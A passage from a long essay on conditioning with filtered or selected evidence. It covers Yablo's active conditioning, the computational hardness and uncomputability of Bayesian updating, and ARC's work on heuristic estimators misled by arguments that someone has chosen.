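Yablo accepts that how someone learns a fact matters, but builds it into the update rule. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and someone learns that Al's or Betty's landed heads. The probability that all three coins landed heads depends on how the person learned this, which Yablo calls the backstory.

If an observer only reads on a sign that Al's and Betty's coins did not both land tails, three equally likely outcomes remain for those two coins, and both are heads in one of them. Cleo's coin has an even chance of heads, so the probability of three heads is 1/6. Now suppose the observer instead sees one of the two coins land heads, without knowing whether it is Al's or Betty's, while a curtain hides the other. The hidden coin and Cleo's each have an even chance of heads, so the probability of three heads is 1/4. Conditioning on "Al's or Betty's landed heads"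 gives 1/6 in both scenarios.

Yablo's alternative, *active conditioning*, uses *truthmakers*, the facts that would make a sentence true. For this sentence they are Al's coin landing heads and Betty's coin landing heads. The observer judges how likely it is that the learning event presented each of these facts, or some combination of them, and then averages:

P_new(H) = the sum, over each possible e, of P_new(the event presented e) × P_old(H | the event presented e)

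Here e is everything relevant that the event presented. When one coin is in view, the event is equally likely to have presented Al's heads or Betty's, and the probability of three heads is 1/4 given either, so the answer is 1/4. The sign presents only the fact that at least one of those two coins landed heads, so the answer is 1/6. The formula resembles Jeffrey's, but its uncertain statements are about what the observer was shown, not directly about how the coins landed.

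An orthodox Bayesian can also get 1/4, by conditioning on "the coin in view landed heads". One of Yablo's objections to this kind of repair is that a critic who already knows the right answer can almost always find a proposition and a prior that yield it, which doesn't help a person decide what to believe. He also thinks that a full description of how someone learned a fact would usually be bafflingly complex. Parts of it might never reach conscious thought, yet the repair assumes the person knew in advance what it would imply.

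The coin example is weak support for the charge of complexity, because "the coin in view landed heads" is short and its consequences are easy to calculate. A variation even favours the orthodox method. The curtain closes and reopens, and the observer again sees a coin showing heads but doesn't know whether it is the same one. If she thinks there is an even chance that she has now seen two different coins, Yablo's rule gives three heads a probability of 3/8.

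But suppose the even chance describes how the curtain works, which is equally likely to reopen on either coin however they landed. The same coin is certain to show heads again, while the other would show heads only half the time, so seeing heads twice makes the odds 2 to 1 that it was the same coin. The correct probability is then 1/3. Yablo's rule also gives 1/3 if the observer supplies the 2-to-1 odds, but she has to find them by ordinary conditioning. Yablo acknowledges that no algorithm determines how seriously to take each possibility.

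He also objects that the requirement to use all one's evidence may be almost impossible to satisfy. Suppose I and H are unrelated, each with a probability of 1/2, and someone then learns I. She can infer "I or H", which on its own would raise H to 2/3, and "I or not-H", which on its own would lower it to 1/3. Any evidence that leaves these out seems to omit something relevant. Someone who conditions on everything together, rather than checking one omission at a time, avoids this problem because I implies both of the other statements and leaves H at 1/2.

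Yablo's approach differs more sharply from conditioning on X when two sentences are true in exactly the same situations. For example, a doctor says that an ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is logically equivalent to "sprained", so if sprains and breaks are independent and the probability of a break is 0.5, conditioning on the sentence's truth leaves that probability unchanged. Yablo thinks it should rise, and his rule raises it to 0.75 if the doctor was equally likely to have found only that the ankle was sprained or that it was both sprained and broken.

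A listener who conditions on claims-X can also become more worried, since a doctor who has found signs of a break is more likely to mention a break. Yablo concedes that a Bayesian could treat the exact words and manner of the report as the evidence. He says the listener would then have to be certain which report she had heard and know beforehand how likely each injury was given each report. He sees nothing definitively wrong with the orthodox approach, but prefers a rule that starts from what the report seems to be about.

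### What would count as a counterexample

A counterexample to the orthodox position would be a case in which conditioning on the observation itself gives a wrong answer. In any such case, the agent must either have an inaccurate prior or sometimes be unable to tell which observation it has made, because otherwise conditioning on it gives probabilities that match the long-run frequencies.

Yablo discusses a puzzle from Alexander Pruss. Infinitely many people each roll a fair die, and an angel announces that all but finitely many of them rolled six. One person's roll can't affect whether this is true, so the announcement is equivalent to "all but finitely many of the others rolled six", which is irrelevant to that person's die. If the angel makes the announcement whenever it is true, conditioning on having heard it seems to leave each person's probability of a six at 1/6. Yablo argues that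 the probability should be at least 1/2, because nobody is more likely to be among the finitely many exceptions than among the rest.

The puzzle doesn't settle the matter, because the announcement had a prior probability of zero, so the usual definition of conditional probability would require dividing by zero. Yablo's answer has its own difficulty. He accepts that an equivalent announcement, worded so that one listener counts as following the pattern if she rolled a three, would raise her probability of a three to at least 1/2. A third wording would do the same for a two. She can't give all three results a probability of 1/2, so if she hears all three announcements, she has to work out which dice the angel examined.

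The subliminal message and the clock violate the assumption that the agent can tell what it observed. The agent therefore sometimes can't follow the orthodox rule, though the rule would still give the right answer. The viewer of the screen might even correct herself without discovering it, if she learned the result of each roll and noticed that her feeling of "not 5 or 6" was followed by a 3 only one time in six. An orthodox Bayesian would say that she had learned to condition on the feeling, while a radical probabilist would say that she had improved her beliefs without a model of where the feeling came from.

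The disagreement is more substantive for reasoners that learn by calculating, because both sides can be asked to produce algorithms. A computable prior that conditioned on each theorem's arrival and learned the same patterns as logical induction would be strong evidence for the orthodox side, but Eisenstat's prior falls well short of this. A proof that no such prior exists would be strong evidence against the orthodox side. Demski has said he can't rule out a fully Bayesian treatment, though he suspects that any prior that avoids the troll will be uncomputable or very limited in what it can learn.

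## Whether the difficulty arises outside logic

Speakers who recite the theorems of PA are rare in practice. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski admitted that he had no practical case in which conditioning on the observation goes wrong. If there is none, his result about honest speakers may matter only to reasoners that work on mathematics.

### Two camps of news sources

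*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* offers one, the newspaper reader faced with two camps of sources of unknown reliability. Each camp includes some reliable sources that report truths selected from the same events. The post then argues as follows:

1. The reader's beliefs form a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run to each uncertain matter from those that directly influence it, with a table of probabilities for each.
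2. Updating a Bayesian network exactly after one observation is *NP-hard*, as Gregory Cooper proved in 1990. A fast method that always worked would also quickly solve a huge family of puzzles, including many scheduling and packing problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method.
3. Approximate answers are no easier. Someone who always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, and guaranteeing any smaller margin of error is NP-hard too.
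4. The two-camp network has this problem because the beliefs within each camp support one another. A single report may tip the reader from one set of beliefs to the other, and she can't feasibly work out which report should do it.
5. Sources may also make mathematical claims, perhaps disguised as claims about economics, so some updates are impossible and not merely slow.

People usually blame political polarisation on faulty reasoning. Phenomenal World, for example, lists the tendency to interpret conflicting evidence as support for one's own opinion. The post argues that a reader without any such bias would still have difficulty.

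The second and third steps describe the hardest networks, and the post doesn't prove that the reader's network is one of them. A commenter asked for a mathematical definition of the network and a proof. The simplest network that fits the description is easy to update. Suppose the reader gives each camp's account an even chance of being right. Each source is reliable with probability 0.7 if its camp is right and 0.3 if its camp is wrong, independently of the other sources. Reliable sources get 90% of checkable details right, and unreliable ones get 50%.

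The reader checks one detail from each of ten sources in each camp, and finds eight correct in camp A and five in camp B. A correct detail from camp A has probability 0.78 if A's account is right and 0.62 if B's is, so it multiplies the odds for A by 1.26. An incorrect one multiplies them by 0.58. For details from camp B, she divides by these factors instead. Together, the twenty details give odds of about 10 to 1 for A's account. Her trust in all twenty sources depends on which account she accepts, as the post describes, but she can still calculate the odds with simple arithmetic.

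The hard cases involve many connected questions. Suppose camp A's sources make a thousand statements like "either the minister lied, or the memo is forged, or the bank knew", covering 300 yes-or-no questions. Deciding whether all the statements can be true together is a standard NP-hard problem, and there are about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of answers. If no combination makes every statement true, at least one source in camp A is wrong, which might change the reader's mind about the whole camp. Cooper's proof builds networks out of such problems.

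The reader's problem is therefore intractable at worst. A finite network has finitely many combinations of answers, so an algorithm can always find the right probability by going through them all. Only the fifth step is an argument for impossibility, and it relies on the mathematics that the example was meant to avoid. Even then, a single mathematical claim wouldn't be enough, because the reader could give it a probability of 0.5. Demski's proof requires an endless series of claims from a speaker the listener trusts.

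One commenter thought the argument would be uninteresting if it followed from the fact that updating on anything is hard. The post's author replied that updating isn't always hard, because a fast approximation exists when every probability in the network stays away from 0 and 1. This reply weakens the example, since a sensible reader wouldn't be certain that any source is reliable or unreliable.

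The known guarantee of a fast approximation covers only a small number of observations, and a news reader has thousands. Many weak reports can together produce near-certainty. Ten independent reports that each favour a claim by 9 to 1 multiply its odds by about 3.5 billion. With enough reports, a network of moderate probabilities can be as hard to update as one that contains certainties.

To get around the problem, other commenters suggested trusting neither camp, or studying how each outlet works and comparing its stories with the text of a law, a court ruling or a scientific paper. Checking documents gives the reader evidence that the outlets did not select and shows her which outlets are accurate. It helps less with events that only the sources witnessed.

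### Running a model forwards and backwards

Working out what a speaker would say in a given situation is often easier than working out the situation from what the speaker said. Suppose the buyer in the clever arguer example doesn't know the formula but can simulate the process. She decides at random whether the box holds a diamond, fills in the ten signs, and sees which ones the arguer would report. She repeats this many times and keeps only the runs in which the simulated arguer names exactly the four signs she heard. About one run in 1,160 matches, and the box holds a diamond in 31% of those, which is the correct probability.

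If there were forty signs and the arguer reported sixteen, each run would still be quick, but only about one in a trillion would match. The buyer can use a simple formula instead of the simulation here because the signs are independent. In other cases, no shortcut is known.

Suppose a speaker picks two 1,000-digit primes at random and announces only their product. The listener wants the probability that the smaller prime ends in 3. With two-digit primes, the product might be 8,051. Its last digit is 1, so the primes must end in 1 and 1, in 3 and 7 in either order, or in 9 and 9. A listener who considers only the last digit will put the probability at about 1/4. But 8,051 factors into the primes 83 and 97, so the correct conditional probability is 1.

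With 1,000-digit primes, the correct probability is again either 0 or 1, but no published method for ordinary computers can find it in a reasonable time. The listener knows exactly how the speaker decides what to say and believes every digit, yet she can't work out what follows. Filtering doesn't cause this difficulty, because the speaker always announces the product, and conditioning on the fact would be just as hard as conditioning on the report. But the rule for filtered evidence makes such problems more common, because the listener must reason backwards through the speaker's choices as well as the events.

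*On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) describes a more general version of the difficulty. A *one-way function* is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who sees the output of such a function on a random string can't efficiently sample from the strings that might have produced it.

### When no algorithm exists

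A listener with enough time could solve all of these problems, but Ackerman and colleagues proved that some updating problems can't be solved in any amount of time. They constructed a pair of random quantities that an algorithm can simulate together to any accuracy, although no algorithm can calculate the probabilities of one given the other. They were interested in probabilistic programming, in which a user describes how some data might arise and the software infers the hidden causes. Their theorem implies that no software can do this for every description.

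A simplified version of their construction uses the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts.

1. Choose a program at random from a numbered list, giving program n a probability of 1/2ⁿ.
2. Toss a coin forever. Every toss is fair, with one exception: if the program halts at step k, toss k lands heads with probability 2/3.
3. To simulate toss k, run the program for k steps and check whether it halts at exactly that step. This always finishes.
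4. Now suppose that someone knows every toss and wants the odds of program n against another program that is known to run forever. If program n also runs forever, the tosses leave the odds unchanged. If it halts, the one biased toss multiplies them by 4/3 for heads or 2/3 for tails.
5. Anyone who could calculate the new odds even roughly could therefore tell whether program n halts.

This example shows that uncomputable conditional probabilities can arise in ordinary probability theory, since nobody in it makes a statement, trusts a speaker or has beliefs about proofs. But it depends on observing an endless series of tosses. After a million tosses, a listener can calculate the odds by running both programs for a million steps.

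In the original construction, a single number measured with perfect precision contains the endless information, much as the binary digits of one number could record the tosses. Ackerman and colleagues show that the conditional probabilities can remain uncomputable even when they vary smoothly with the measurement. But under fairly mild conditions, they become computable if the measurement has independent random error. An error of about one part in a million hides nearly everything after the twentieth binary digit. Under suitable conditions, the probabilities are also computable when the observation is one of a list of separate possibilities, such as a sentence in a newspaper.

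This theorem doesn't make the news reader's task impossible, because real measurements contain errors and real reports are finite. The task could still be impractical, since a computable probability may take longer to calculate than the time the reader has.

### Selected arguments

A speaker can select arguments as well as facts. The blue stamp on the box is a fact that a buyer who hasn't seen the box can't work out alone. An argument points out something that already follows from what the listener knows, such as that two dates in a contract she has read can't both be right. A listener with unlimited computing power would already have noticed the conflict. The troll's implications were arguments in this sense, but the same thing happens whenever people have more information than they have time to think about.

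The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to predict the behaviour of neural networks by analysing their structure, has studied how a reasoner should respond to such arguments. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask for a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator always gives an answer and revises it when it receives another argument, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a complete proof.

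By default, it applies the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think they are related. For example, a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 2 up to N. Further arguments, such as that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raise this estimate by about 30%. The same presumption also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, and this prediction changes only when someone supplies the argument that one of the two numbers is always even.

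Christiano and colleagues list six requirements:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant does the same to its estimate.
- If an argument proves that a quantity is at least zero, so is the estimate.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
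- The estimator presumes independence unless an argument gives a reason not to.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all six. Their best candidate tracks the correlations mentioned in the arguments and treats the others as zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and we know from the arguments that X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, as do Y and Z. The candidate then treats the correlation between X and Z as zero and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, although a square can't be negative.

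An estimator that met all six requirements could still be misled by selected arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before calculating any digit, the estimator should count each as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, for a total of 90. Each argument it then receives is a calculation of one digit. The true total is 78, but an arguer who chooses which digits to show can move the estimate far in either direction.

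| Digits shown | Estimate of the total |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| The nine digits that are 5 or more | 109.5 |
| The eleven digits that are 4 or less | 58.5 |
| All twenty | 78 |

The remedy is the same as for the clever arguer. A listener who knows that the arguer shows every digit of 5 or more can infer that the other eleven are between 0 and 4. Counting each of these as 2 gives a total of 82, much closer to the truth. Christiano and colleagues likewise concluded in 2022 that robust estimates from untrusted arguments require beliefs about how the arguments were selected, and that an estimator with no assumptions about the selection can't produce such estimates.

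They also found that two obvious safeguards fail. The first is knowing that the quantity lies within certain limits. For some infinite sums, an arguer can still push the estimate back and forth forever between values near the two limits, much as the troll does. The second is letting two arguers compete. Suppose a sum has thirty terms, ten worth 2 and twenty worth −1, so the total is 0. The estimator counts each unseen term as 0, and the two sides take turns showing one term each. After ten turns each, the estimate is 20 − 10, or 10. One side has then run out of terms, and the other needs ten more turns to bring the estimate back to 0. In an infinite sum of this kind, neither side ever runs out, and the estimate can grow without limit even though the true total is finite. A rival arguer therefore helps most when both sides have time to present all their terms.

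Christiano and colleagues thought these failures affect only badly behaved quantities. They wrote that the whole project would be called into question if selected arguments could prevent convergence for any quantity.

The 2024 paper added a requirement, similar to conservation of expected evidence, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In one version, its estimate of what it will believe after further arguments must equal its present estimate. For example, before it sees the digit of √101, it should expect its later estimate of the total to be 90. The requirement doesn't stop the arguer in the table, because it applies to a fixed list of arguments and the arguer chooses the list after looking at the digits.

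An estimator might also satisfy the requirement trivially, by recognising questions about its own later estimates and repeating its present one. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried requiring the average error to be zero over a whole class of problems. For one simple class, they showed that combining two estimates in this way with a weighted sum is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP-hard puzzle. For another, the combined estimate was sometimes negative for sums with no negative terms. They found no requirement that satisfied them, and listed selected arguments as a separate unsolved problem. One idea, called surprise accounting, penalises an argument for each calculation it contains. They noted that this would help people search for good arguments but would not prevent a selected argument from misleading the estimator.

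ARC's later work has moved towards more specific goals. In 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* took up the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous mathematical coincidence must have a reason. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's shift that year towards predicting a neural network's outputs better than is possible by running it on random inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for simple, very wide, untrained networks. Because that method does its own analysis, with no outside arguer choosing its evidence, it doesn't show how a listener should respond to arguments that somebody else has picked.

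### What an unreachable ideal can tell a reasoner

A defender of the orthodox rule can accept all these results and still hold that a reasoner should aim to condition on the whole observation, even if she can't achieve it. This advice is useful when she can get closer to the answer with more effort. The buyer who simulates the clever arguer, for example, knows that more runs will bring her closer to the right probability. A million runs produce about 860 matches, which is usually enough to get within 0.03 of that probability.

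Without such a method, a reasoner can't tell from the ideal which mistake to correct first. Suppose a buyer has heard the arguer's four signs and makes two mistakes. He thinks the signs have nothing to do with diamonds, and he ignores the signs the arguer left out. His probability stays at 0.5, but it should be 0.31. If he first learns how strongly the signs indicate a diamond, he moves to 0.84, further from the right answer. If he first learns to consider the missing signs, he stays at 0.5, then moves to 0.31 when he learns how strongly the signs indicate a diamond. Each correction brings his reasoning closer to the ideal, but the first order temporarily makes his belief less accurate, and he may have to decide before he has made both corrections.

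The defender could tell him to start with the correction likely to help most. But estimating which one that is takes more calculation, and he would also have to decide how much of that calculation to do.

The ideal of logical omniscience can even seem to lead to the wrong response. Schwarz, in *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, considers someone who correctly evaluates statistical data, then receives misleading evidence that she made a mistake. The data still support her conclusion, so an agent that never miscalculated would ignore the warning. A person who sometimes miscalculates should take it seriously. If she gets such problems right 90% of the time, and the warning is four times as likely when she is wrong, her odds of being right fall from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of 0.69. She can calculate this with Bayes's rule, but she has to get the 90% from her own record, because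 a logically omniscient agent would assign zero probability to a miscalculation.
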